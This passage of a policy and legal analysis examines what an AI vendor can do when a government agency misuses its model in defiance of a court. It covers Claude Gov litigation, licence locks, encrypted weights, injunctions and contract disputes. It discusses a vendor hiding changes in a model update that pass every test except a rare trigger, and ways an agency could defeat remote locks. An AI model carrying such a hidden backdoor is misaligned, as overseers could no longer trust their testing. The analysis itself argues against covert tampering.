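
Another document raised doubts about how much refusal the department would tolerate. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a version of the contract that called for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that this was a draft, that it had rejected the language, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. The document isn't marked as a draft, and the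 records request covered only final contracts. OpenAI's denial is specific and may be true. Even so, the department evidently wanted a model that refused less, and it is the customer whose requests OpenAI would be blocking.

The parties also haven't made clear who decides whether a use is unlawful. The published terms don't name a judge, arbitrator or official to decide. In March, Altman told employees that Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the contract, according to The Intercept. Alan Rozenshtein, a former national security lawyer at the Justice Department, told the outlet that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently.

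OpenAI might not learn the department's legal theory. Laperruque notes that the executive branch has never disclosed why it thinks its purchases of commercial data comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has ruled on them. He also cites the Justice Department memos of 2001 that defended dragnet surveillance and torture. Officials treated those memos as law for years before the government revoked them.

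A court ruling would help OpenAI show a breach of contract, but the department could still dispute it. Suppose a judge found that troops had used OpenAI's model to break the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the military's role in policing. OpenAI could claim the right to terminate the contract because the use breached its clause on domestic law enforcement. The department could answer that the judge was wrong and that it was appealing. But OpenAI also claims "full discretion" over the safety stack, so it could presumably add a filter before the dispute was settled.

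The blogger thezvi reaches a similar conclusion in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk*. He thinks the contract terms hardly matter and that the deal depends on mutual trust, the safety stack and Altman's professed readiness to cut off service. This seems about right. OpenAI can enforce the limits when a breach is visible in the requests and it is willing to upset its customer. The evidence of that willingness is mixed. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI restated all three limits in July but described the role of companies as helping to inform decisions, "not make them alone". A company that believes this may well wait for a judge or Congress before it blocks anything.

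### Microsoft's cut-off and the limits of what a vendor can see

Microsoft has shown that a large vendor will sometimes cut off some services to a military customer. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing a huge archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

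Brad Smith was unusually open about what Microsoft had and hadn't looked at. It never opened the customer's content, because its privacy commitments prohibited this. Reviewers used Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and messages. The records showed that the ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands as well as AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's story, but they didn't show what the stored files contained. Smith thanked the Guardian and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not access.

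The cut was fairly precise, since Microsoft disabled particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. It was also slow, coming seven weeks after the first story. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of that story and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. No court had ruled against the unit, and much of the dispute was about storage, not a language model. But a vendor in an interbranch conflict could easily be in the same position, controlling the account without being able to see the work done through it.

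One way this happens is through no-retention terms, under which the vendor doesn't keep a customer's prompts and answers after it has returned the answers. OpenAI keeps logs for abuse monitoring for 30 days by default, as Ansari notes, but customers can opt for zero retention. A filter can still check each request as it passes through, but the vendor can't go back after a ruling and find out which of last month's requests produced the arrest lists, so it has little to build a new filter from.

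An agency can keep the vendor from reading its stored files by encrypting them with its own key, but it normally has to decrypt the text before a model can process it. Some chips can now hide data from the machine's owner even during processing, which is called confidential computing. This might let an agency hide its requests from the company that runs the model. Ansari found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documented confidential computing for their models, though he thinks vendors could build it into their services within two or three years.

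A vendor's leverage depends on how narrowly it can act. Suppose the agency sends 200,000 requests a day through one account, and 2,000 of them serve the arrest programme. A vendor that can read the requests might block most of those 2,000, along with a few unrelated ones. If it sees only the daily total, it can only allow all 200,000 or stop them all. The agency is unlikely to believe a threat to halt all its work over one per cent of it. Most vendors in that position would probably do nothing until a court ordered them to act.

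If each programme has its own account, the vendor can suspend the arrest programme's account and leave the rest running, without reading anything. This works only if the agency sorts its requests honestly, and an agency that is defying a judge has a reason not to. It could send the arrest files through the translation account instead. Even then, a vendor that counts requests might notice translation traffic rising by 2,000 a day just after the arrest account closed.

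## What the vendor can still do after handing over the weights

Suppose the immigration agency has its own copy of the model on an isolated network, and keeps using it to pick people for arrest after the judge's injunction. The vendor can't scan the requests, cap them or suspend the account, because the requests never reach it. It can still decline to supply a better model, withdraw its engineers, cancel the licence or object in public. Any refusals it trained into the model also remain. None of this is likely to stop the arrests on the day the judge rules, though some of it might matter after a few months.

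The best public evidence on this comes from Anthropic's litigation over Claude Gov, because both sides had to tell a judge what a vendor could do to a model it had already delivered.

### What Judge Lin found about Claude Gov

On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully. Her ruling also describes how Claude Gov works on the Department of War's systems. The department had used it since March 2025 through other companies' platforms. Anthropic's role in deployment ends once it has provided the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, the model doesn't change or get worse by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see what anyone asks it.

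Anthropic also can't patch the model, so it has to train a new one that replaces the old one completely. Cloud companies and the department run their own security tests and evaluations before they approve the new model. The testers give it prompts that imitate the intended work and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the department's feedback.

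Claude Gov's built-in monitor doesn't help Anthropic because the company can't read the monitor's risk scores. If the immigration agency had such a system, a request for an arrest list might get a high score that only the agency or its cloud operator could see.

That left the usage policy, a purely contractual limit. Judge Lin noted that by January 2026 it was looser than the commercial policy. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

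Most of these facts rest on a written declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not rebut it, and its lawyers relied on his description of the department's testing. Anthropic had an obvious interest in looking harmless, so an outside engineer's inspection would be useful too. But the government had the opposite interest, and the department and its contractors ran the systems. An official mentioned an audit for malicious intrusions in Anthropic's existing technology, but the government never claimed that the audit had found any. Ramasamy's account is therefore fairly strong evidence about Claude Gov on the department's systems, though it provides little evidence about Claude on other platforms.

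### From a kill switch to a tampered update

Emil Michael set out the government's initial concern in a March memo, warning that Anthropic might disable Claude, as well as alter it, if it thought the department had crossed the company's red lines. In a 17 March declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, he dropped that claim in another declaration and discussed only the risk from model updates.

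Anthropic denied in April that it had a kill switch. By the summer, the department's lawyers were telling Judge Lin that the department now feared "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a new version with hidden changes, and that real-time access was not its "true concern".

The lawyers argued over this at a hearing on 30 July, which Parloff (2026) recorded as it happened in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. James Harlow, for the government, pointed out that the army can take a rifle apart to check it, but nobody can do that with a frontier model. He said the department needs the latest models, and each new one gives Anthropic another chance to add an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker couldn't just as easily hide something in its next shipment. Harlow replied that models are so large and opaque that they differ even from ordinary software.

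Michael Mongan, for Anthropic, answered that the memo had mainly been about control after deployment, and that the government turned to control before deployment only once Anthropic had shown that it had no control afterwards. He also argued that a real saboteur would agree to everything and do the sabotage quietly, rather than start a dispute over usage restrictions.

Mongan's point about the saboteur is good, and the change of story makes the government's reasons look weaker, but the new worry makes more technical sense than the old one. The vendor decides what goes into the next model, and a model trained to behave normally except in some rare situation could pass every test that leaves that situation out. Judge Lin answered that the department tests each model, decides when to deploy it, and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss tampering. Her answer is a strong reply to the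 claim that Anthropic was an urgent threat, but it doesn't prove that the tests would work. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Two of the three appeals judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, were more receptive. At the May argument, they suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to find a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In September they formed the majority that upheld a separate exclusion of Anthropic under another statute. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised and necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

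A vendor shouldn't secretly tamper with a model to help a court. The judge couldn't supervise the tampering, officials might rely on the model's bad answers in lawful work, and it would justify every later warning about disloyal vendors. The vendor can use all its other options openly.

### Refusals that travel with the weights

The main weakness of a trained-in refusal is that the vendor has to choose it before the dispute begins. If the vendor finished training a model in March, the training data won't include a judge's June injunction against the arrest programme. Officials write the prompts and don't have to mention the injunction, so even a model trained to follow the law would depend on the information they gave it.

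A vendor can train a model to refuse a type of task, but not to refuse a particular programme. For example, it might train the model not to build files on the political views of ordinary citizens. That could work reasonably well, because the request itself often looks suspicious. Ranking people for arrest is different, since immigration officers do it lawfully most days. A model that always refused would obstruct the lawful arrests too, and the agency would probably have rejected it during testing.

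The government can also treat refusals as evidence against the vendor, as it did with the CDC's blocked prompts. The appeals court's majority went further and counted restrictions trained into Claude as a way of "manipulating" the product, whatever Anthropic's motives, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

It isn't clear how far the department wants to go in removing such restrictions. Harlow told Judge Lin that it had never asked Anthropic for a special model, only for the product without external limits on its use, but the disputed OpenAI contract document called for "minimal refusal rates". A department that wanted fewer refusals might not need the vendor's help, because whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it to refuse less.

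### What withholding the next version costs the agency

The vendor can stop delivering new models. The agency's existing model will keep working as before, so the agency misses only the improvements in the new ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark results into one index. In September 2026, Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a model that was at the frontier when the vendor stopped supplying updates would be roughly 7 points behind after six months.

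The agency can limit that loss by switching to the best open model and replacing it as better ones appear. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that open models were about four months behind the frontier. At 14 points a year, that gap is a little under 5 points (14 × 4/12), so the agency should stay about 5 points behind however long the dispute lasts. If another vendor will supply a frontier model, the loss falls close to zero once that model is running.

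| Months without updates | Frozen model, points behind the frontier | Best open model, points behind | Willing rival vendor, points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.7 | about 0 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 4.7 | about 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 4.7 | about 0 |
| 12 | 14 | 4.7 | about 0 |

On these figures, an agency with no rival vendor would do best to keep the frozen model for the first four months and then switch to an open one. The vendor's threat would reach its maximum value, about 5 points, at the switch.

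The estimate assumes that the frontier keeps moving at the same speed, that open models stay four months behind, and that the frozen model was the best available on the day updates stopped. It also assumes that the index measures something the agency cares about and that the switch costs nothing.

The last assumption is the least realistic. After the March decision, the department's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and at the July hearing Harlow expected them to finish by 30 September. If an agency relied on a frozen model through a changeover of that length, it would fall about 7 points behind the frontier before it could catch up by switching to the rival's model. A switch should be much faster on a service such as Bedrock in GovCloud.

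Testing also takes time. If the agency's model was already three months old when updates stopped, it started 3.5 points behind, and an open model would overtake it after only one month. But if the open model also needs three months of testing, the break-even point returns to four months.

An American military customer might also rule out many of the open models. Grogan observed in March 2026 that the leading open reasoning models came mostly from Chinese institutions. If the department accepted only American models, and those were ten months behind (an illustrative figure), switching would leave it nearly 12 points short. It would do better to keep the frozen model for most of a year. The vendor's leverage therefore depends heavily on which substitutes the customer will accept.

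The availability of rival vendors probably matters more than any of this. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors, and Secretary Hegseth had already told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. A company that withholds its next model on its own therefore loses a customer without depriving the government of much. The threat to withhold would work only if the other frontier companies held back too.

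An index average can also hide an ability that matters greatly to one customer. In April 2026, while the government was defending in court its exclusion of Anthropic, senior White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Judge Lin cited news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Apparently the executive still wanted Anthropic's next model, even though it had declared the company a security risk. If no rival matches a model at finding software flaws, the agencies that defend networks have a strong reason to stay on good terms with its maker, even if the overall scores are close.

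For the arrest programme, 7 points hardly matter, because a model that could sort immigration files in June can still sort them in December. Withholding updates gives the vendor the most leverage where the agency's opponents are also improving, as in cyber operations, and the least in routine administration.

### Support staff and the licence

Withdrawing support staff also takes time to have an effect. The model can answer prompts without an Anthropic engineer, but the software around it may break, and someone has to connect the model to new databases and adapt it to new tasks. In July 2025, the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million to help bring AI into its work, so the company's staff presumably did more than deliver the model. The department could turn to the contractors that run the surrounding platforms, who may not have much to replace because Anthropic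 had a small role in running Claude Gov.

Support is probably most valuable while an agency is moving to another vendor. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services for up to six months, and President Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it wasn't "helpful during this phase out period". Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. The executive evidently saw some value in that help, but withholding it would mainly have made the departure messier and would not have stopped any particular use of Claude in the meantime.

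Ending the licence takes away permission to use the model, but the customer's copy still runs. The vendor also has to show that the customer broke the terms, which is difficult without seeing the prompts. A judge's findings about the arrest programme could help show this, particularly if they described how officials used the model.

A cancelled licence is more likely to influence a contractor than the agency itself. Judge Lin noted that the companies whose platforms carried Claude for the department had themselves agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. If Anthropic cancelled their rights, a contractor that continued anyway would risk a lawsuit from Anthropic, whose products it may also sell to many other customers. Some contractors might stop for that reason, while others would decide that their relationship with the Pentagon was more important. Anthropic would have a weaker claim against the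 government, because US law generally gives patent and copyright owners only compensation when the government uses their property without permission.

In its February statement, Anthropic said it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue to stop firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party from using Claude. That suggests that the main obstacle to cutting off Claude Gov users would be a lack of means rather than unwillingness, though cutting off its own government during a military operation would take much more nerve.

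### Objecting in public

A vendor can tell a court, Congress or the press what its model can do and why a particular use worries it. This may be its most useful contribution, because a judge trying to enforce an injunction may not know that officials could rerun the forbidden programme with one prompt. But the vendor has to find out about the misuse first, and without logs it has to rely on journalists, court filings or people who work with the system.

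Even asking how its model is used can get a vendor into trouble. Michael said that an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. The government later cited the question as a reason to distrust the company. Parloff recorded that when Judge Lin wanted to know what the executive had asked, Harlow replied that the question wasn't suitable for the public record. Harlow also maintained that company executives have no business questioning how and why the military uses their technology.

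Nobody identified anything Anthropic had done to interfere with the operation, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company did not object to that use. If the government's view prevailed, a vendor that had handed over its weights would have very little room to act. It couldn't see the prompts, and it would run a serious risk by asking someone who could see them.

Open criticism is even riskier. On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused the department's terms, and the next day the president and Hegseth announced their measures against Anthropic. Judge Lin found that they were retaliating for protected speech, while the appeals court attributed the separate exclusion to the contract dispute. Whichever court is right, the timing may make cautious executives reluctant to criticize the government publicly.

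Public objection still has one advantage over the vendor's other options, because it doesn't depend on the agency needing anything from the vendor. An agency with a good substitute for the model may still be embarrassed when the vendor explains in open court how the model works. Secrecy limits this, though, because staff who learned about a classified use through their clearances can't simply describe it to a reporter.

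### Locks that would restore remote control

A vendor could try to keep some control by building a lock into the delivered system. The simplest is an expiring licence. The software that loads the model checks a file with the vendor's digital signature and an end date, and won't start the model after that date. Companies have sold ordinary software this way for decades. An expiring licence can work on an air-gapped network if a courier brings a new file every few months.

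The lock is in the loading software, though, so anyone who can copy the weights in readable form can load them into a different program that doesn't check the date. Setting the computer's clock back may also defeat a badly designed lock. An expiring licence would probably restrain a contractor that wants to honour its agreement, but not a determined agency with good engineers.

A stronger design keeps the weights encrypted. The vendor holds the decryption key and releases it only to a protected area inside a chip, after the chip has proved which software it is running. The agency can then use the model without having a readable copy. Confidential computing, which can also protect a customer's requests from the vendor, would here protect the vendor's model from the customer.

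Chips with these features are already on sale, but a vendor would struggle to rely on them in this setting. An isolated network can't contact the vendor for a key, so someone has to carry the key in or store it there in advance. Once the model is running, the chip already has the key, so withholding the next one has no effect until the machine restarts or the key expires. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also extracted secrets from protected chips, and here a military agency controls the room that houses the machines. Ansari found no mechanism adequate in much the same situation.

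Other proposals put the lock in the chip, which would slow down or stop working unless it received a fresh licence. Much of the interest comes from people who want to enforce export controls on AI chips. This is the least mature of these ideas, since chip makers would have to build the lock into new hardware and defend it against owners with plenty of time and money. It would also be the hardest to escape, because the agency couldn't get round it by loading an open model on the same machines. But whoever issued the chip licences, probably not the model vendor, would hold the power, and using it would also stop all the lawful work on those chips.

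In any of these designs, the length of the licence determines how soon the vendor can act. If the vendor renews the licence every 90 days and a court rules at a random point in the cycle, the vendor waits 45 days on average before it can withhold a renewal. Judge Boasberg's order on the deportation flights lasted 23 days, so a 90-day licence would have had about a one-in-four chance of coming up for renewal in that time. A one-week licence would let the vendor act much sooner, but the agency would need 52 deliveries a year to keep its model running.

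Even a military customer that respects the courts has good reasons to refuse all this. A courier may not reach a ship or a forward base before the licence expires. An enemy that stole the vendor's signing key, or just disrupted the deliveries, might be able to shut down models across the armed forces. Commanders would also have to plan for the vendor going bankrupt or making a billing mistake.

The Pentagon also has a clear political objection. Michael complained that Anthropic's leaders had wanted officials to call the company in real time for permission to go beyond one of its red lines. A licence that needs renewing would require a similar request at each renewal. A licence lock would also have removed Anthropic's best factual defence, since Judge Lin relied heavily on the company's inability to interfere with a deployed model. Michael's original warning about a remote shut-off would then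 have been technically correct.

The September ruling makes it riskier for vendors to build in a lock that helps a court enforce its orders. The National Law Review's analysis warned that, on the court's reading, the government could treat a supplier's ability to cut off access for non-payment as a supply-chain risk. A second National Law Review commentary, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, also read the decision as depending on whether a supplier could deny or limit functions the government considers necessary, whatever the supplier intends. The lock would fit that description almost perfectly, and the vendor would have to disclose it to a customer that can buy a model without one.

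## What a court or legislature can require of the vendor

A vendor willing to stop an unlawful programme may still be afraid to act first, and a court order would help. But most of the relevant law developed around telephone lines, websites and river works, and no court appears to have applied it to an AI company serving an agency that was defying a judge.

### When an injunction against the agency covers the vendor

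Under Rule 65(d)(2) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys, and "other persons who are in active concert or participation" with any of them. It binds only those who have "actual notice" of the order. An email with the order attached would normally be enough.

The rule exists so that a defendant can't escape an injunction by getting other people to do what the judge has forbidden, as the Supreme Court explained in *Regal Knitwear Co. v. NLRB* (1945). Judge Learned Hand set out its limit in *Alemite Manufacturing Corp. v. Staff* (1930). A court can't "enjoin the world at large", so an outsider who acts independently may do what the injunction forbids the defendant to do. The vendor is therefore at risk only if the agency is breaking the order and the vendor is knowingly helping it.

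Continued API service could well meet that test. The closest precedent is probably *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015). Record companies had obtained an order against the operators of a pirate music site, and Cloudflare, a company that speeds up and protects websites, kept serving the site after learning of the order. Cloudflare argued that its service was automatic and that the site would stay online without it. A federal trial judge in New York rejected both arguments and held that the order covered Cloudflare. Under this judge's reasoning, the agency's ability to switch to another model the same afternoon wouldn't excuse an AI vendor.

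The vendor could cite *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010) in reply. A family had won an injunction against people who posted defamatory claims about them on a complaints website, and the website refused to take the posts down. The federal appeals court in Chicago held that the injunction didn't cover the website, because the site had made its agreement with the posters before the judge ruled and had done nothing relevant since. But a vendor that computes a new answer to each request is doing more than a website that leaves an old post online. It would be hard to call the vendor inactive if it ranked the next 500 files knowing they were for the forbidden arrests.

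Usually the vendor won't know which requests those are, and a judge is unlikely to treat translating letters as help with unlawful arrests. The injunction may also be narrow. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that trial judges probably can't block a policy for everyone when a narrower order would protect the people who sued. If the order protects 40 named people, the vendor would have to recognise those 40 among thousands of files. A judge can hold someone in civil contempt only if there is no "fair ground of doubt" that the order barred the conduct, so a vendor that honestly can't tell the requests apart has a decent defence. That defence is weaker if the plaintiffs have told the vendor which account the programme uses.

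A court would find it much harder to bind a vendor that delivered the weights before the ruling and has done nothing since. The vendor's position is close to the website's in *Blockowicz*, and stronger because it doesn't host anything. That could change if the vendor sent an engineer to repair the arrest software or supplied a better model for it, since either would be new help given after notice of the ruling. When the model runs on Bedrock, AWS performs each calculation, so the plaintiffs would do better to send the order to AWS than to Anthropic.

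The Supreme Court suggested in *Regal Knitwear* that people unsure whether an injunction covers a transaction could ask the court to clarify, and a vendor can do the same. Asking would reveal to the customer that the vendor is thinking about stopping service. But it might also produce an order that names the vendor, which would be far more useful to the vendor than its own lawyers' opinion.

### Orders addressed to the vendor

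A judge might also directly order the vendor to help. The All Writs Act, first passed in 1789, lets federal courts issue "all writs necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". The leading case is *United States v. New York Telephone Co.* (1977). The FBI was investigating illegal gambling and had a court order for a device that records the numbers a telephone dials. The company gave the FBI some information but refused to lease it the lines it needed to install the device discreetly. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the judge could make the company help.

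The majority relied on three facts. First, the company wasn't far removed from the matter, since suspects were using its lines. Second, the help would cost little, the FBI would pay for it, and the company used such devices itself. Third, the FBI had no other workable way to do the job. The Court also wrote that the act can reach people who have done nothing wrong but are "in a position to frustrate the implementation of a court order". The act could therefore reach a vendor that wasn't acting in concert with the agency, which makes it broader than Rule 65(d)(2).

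Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI raised the question of how much work a court can demand from a company. A magistrate judge in California ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI get into an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people two to four weeks, and objected that the All Writs Act did not let a court make a company create a tool that weakened its own product. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before the court ruled on Apple's objection. In a separate case in Brooklyn, another magistrate judge refused to make Apple unlock a drug dealer's phone. He thought Apple was too remote from the crime and that the government was asking for a power Congress had considered but not granted.

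An order to suspend the arrest programme's key would resemble the telephone case. The vendor can already suspend keys, does so when customers don't pay, and needs only minutes to do it. An order to build a classifier that recognises forbidden arrest lists is closer to the Apple case, and the vendor could fairly argue that this is too much to require. If the weights are on an isolated government network, the vendor isn't in a position to frustrate anything. A judge could order the vendor not to send the next version, or to explain to the court how the model works, but couldn't sensibly order it to switch the model off.

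In the telephone and Apple cases, the executive asked for the help. Here a private plaintiff would ask a judge to order a company to act against the executive, and the government would object that the judge was running an agency through its supplier. That objection isn't frivolous. The judge would at least have to show why orders to the agency had failed, because the act only fills gaps left by ordinary remedies. No court has decided whether the act allows an order to suspend an AI service to a government.

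### Subpoenas for logs, and fines

A judge may need to find out what happened before ordering anyone to stop. Under Rule 45, a litigant can subpoena documents and electronic records from a nonparty that has them in its "possession, custody, or control". The court must cancel or narrow the subpoena if it covers privileged material or imposes an undue burden.

Courts have already ordered an AI company to keep and hand over its logs. In May 2025, in the copyright case that the New York Times and others brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge told the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered it to produce 20 million of them with identifying details removed. OpenAI was a defendant, whereas a vendor subpoenaed in someone else's case can ask the court for a lighter burden. OpenAI also said the preservation order didn't affect business customers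 with zero-retention agreements, which a government agency would probably have.

The executive would probably try to stop the vendor from answering. It could claim that the logs contain state secrets, a claim courts often accept. The vendor might itself cite the Stored Communications Act, which generally bars providers of certain communication and storage services from giving private litigants the contents of customers' messages. Whether the Act covers prompts to a government chatbot is unsettled. A judge could avoid some of these obstacles by ordering the agency, which is a party to the case, to consent or to produce its own copy of the logs. If the agency holds the weights, its copy is the only one.

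A court can punish a disobedient vendor more easily than a disobedient agency, because the vendor has bank accounts, no sovereign immunity and shareholders who would object to fines. In 2023 Twitter was three days late in handing over records from Donald Trump's account under a search warrant. The judge had set a fine of $50,000 for the first day, doubling every day after that, for a total of $350,000. The fine for the tenth day alone would have been $25.6 million. No AI company would let such fines run for two weeks, whereas an executive branch that has resisted the courts for a year might barely notice a fine on one of its lawyers.

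### What Congress can require

Congress can forbid the agency to use AI to select people for arrest, or forbid companies to supply AI for that purpose. The ban on the agency applies whether the vendor or the government holds the weights, but it relies on obedience from officials who may already be ignoring the law. The ban on suppliers applies to companies that fear penalties, but it can't take back a model they have already delivered.

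A ban on suppliers also needs someone to enforce it. In 2024 Congress barred companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, with penalties of up to $5,000 per user. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. Within days, President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it. Apple and Google put the app back in their stores after the attorney general assured them they wouldn't be punished. Only the attorney general could sue under that law. For a similar ban to work when the executive won't enforce it, Congress would have to let someone else sue, perhaps the people the agency arrested.

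Congress can also withhold funding. The Constitution allows no money to leave the Treasury without an appropriation, and Congress often prohibits the use of appropriated funds for a particular activity. A ban on buying AI licences would have little effect on an agency that already has the weights or pays almost nothing for access. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's access for $1. A ban on spending anything on the arrest programme is much stronger, because it also covers salaries and electricity.

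The Antideficiency Act forbids officials to spend or commit more than an appropriation makes available. It also generally forbids them to accept volunteer services, so a vendor can't simply keep an unfunded programme going for free. An official who breaks the act can be fired, and a knowing and wilful breach is a crime. But the act doesn't bind vendors, and nobody appears ever to have been prosecuted under it. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, found that the Defense Department had broken the act by moving five prisoners out of Guantánamo Bay without the notice Congress required. The department disagreed, and the finding had little effect.

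Private people can sometimes enforce a spending limit when Congress can't. In *United States v. McIntosh* (2016), a federal appeals court let defendants challenge their marijuana prosecutions because Congress had barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical marijuana laws. But in 2019 the Supreme Court let the government keep building a border wall with disputed funds, partly because the challengers probably had no right to sue over the spending limit. Someone facing arrest seems closer to the marijuana defendants' position than the wall's challengers were.

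A committee may find it easiest to subpoena the vendor. The Senate can sue a private company in federal court for ignoring a subpoena, under a statute that mostly excludes executive officials. But the executive can try to stop the company from complying. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the letters in which the FBI had asked it to help with warrantless wiretaps. AT&T was ready to hand them over, but the Justice Department sued to stop it, and the appeals court twice told the two branches to negotiate. An AI vendor with a few relevant emails and staff who hold security clearances could easily end up in the same position.

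| Tool | Whom it binds | If the vendor runs the model | If the agency holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injunction against the agency | Agency; perhaps a vendor that knowingly helps | Vendor may have to stop serving the programme | Works on the agency alone, unless the vendor gives new help |
| All Writs Act order | Vendor | Could require it to suspend an account | Could require testimony or withholding an update, not a shutdown |
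| Subpoena for logs | Whoever has them | Useful if the vendor keeps logs | Has to go to the agency or its operator |
| Ban on the agency's activity | Agency | Works on the agency; gives the vendor a reason to stop | Works on the agency alone |
| Ban on supplying the activity | Vendor | Could end the service | Stops updates and support only |
| Spending limit | Officials | Stops payment, and perhaps service | Stops the work only if it covers the activity itself |
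| Congressional subpoena | Vendor or officials | Can reveal how the agency uses the model | Can reveal the contract and what the model can do |

### Who decides what is lawful

The vendor's contract may conflict with what a court or legislature requires. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the courts, the agency's lawyers and the vendor might each claim the authority to decide what is lawful.

The best reading of "lawful" is lawful in fact, which a court ultimately decides. If the parties had meant "whatever the agency considers lawful", they could have written that. A use that violates a binding injunction also seems unlawful, even if the agency expects to win its appeal, because people must obey an order until a court lifts it. But no court has interpreted such a clause in an AI contract, and a final ruling often takes a long time.

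Under an ordinary federal contract, the vendor first submits a claim to the contracting officer, who manages the contract for the agency on the other side of the dispute. By statute, the officer's decision is final unless the vendor appeals to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. The board or court considers the matter afresh, but mostly to decide who owes whom money, and neither is set up to halt an arrest programme within days.

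The vendor also can't normally stop work during a dispute. The standard disputes clause in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook, requires the contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" and comply with the contracting officer's decisions until the dispute is over. In *When Deft Hands Are Needed*, Trope applies this rule to Project Maven, the Pentagon contract under which Google's AI identified objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 Google employees asked the company to cancel the contract. Trope thinks Google probably couldn't have cancelled it, and that stopping work would probably have put the company in material breach if the usual defence purchasing rules applied. Google finished the contract and didn't seek another.

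Trope adds that agencies file a report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and that officials consult these reports when they award later contracts. The public can't see them, even under the Freedom of Information Act, so a vendor that stopped work to support a judge might never be able to show an outsider what the agency had written about it.

Many federal contracts don't let a vendor terminate for a breach as easily as commercial contracts do, although OpenAI says it has this power "as with any contract". The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing deals for agencies across the government, has long limited suppliers in its standard terms for commercial products. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken a licence may not suspend the licence unless the contract allows it, and must keep performing while it pursues a claim.

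The duty to keep performing has exceptions. In *Malone v. United States* (1988), a federal appeals court excused a painting contractor who had stopped work, because the government had already seriously breached the contract. A vendor might argue that using its model in defiance of a judge is just as serious a breach. If it stopped work and lost that argument, the vendor would be the party in breach. The duty should also give way if Rule 65(d)(2) or a direct order covers the vendor, because a contract can't oblige a company to commit contempt.

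"Other transaction" agreements may give the vendor more room. Congress lets some agencies use these to buy research and prototypes outside the normal purchasing rules, and the Defense Department used one for its original $200 million award to OpenAI in June 2025. The statutory disputes process and the duty to keep working don't apply automatically, so the parties negotiate their own terms. The vendor could obtain a right to suspend service as soon as a court rules against a programme, or it could accept terms worse for itself than the standard clause. If OpenAI's February terms amended the June 2025 agreement, its claim that it could terminate is more plausible than under an ordinary contract, but the claim depends on a disputes clause that OpenAI hasn't published.

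### GSA's clause on AI contracts

In March 2026 GSA proposed to settle much of this in the government's favour. The first draft of GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" while the contract lasted. It also said that the system must not refuse work because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". A filter that blocked arrest lists because the vendor disliked them would have broken this rule, but one that carried out a court order probably wouldn't have, since obeying a judge isn't discretionary. Refusals trained into the model were a middle case, because the draft didn't require the vendor to retrain it.

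GSA narrowed its proposal in June after the industry objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revised draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract or order. That limit would help a vendor whose model was ordered for translation but was being used to rank people for arrest.

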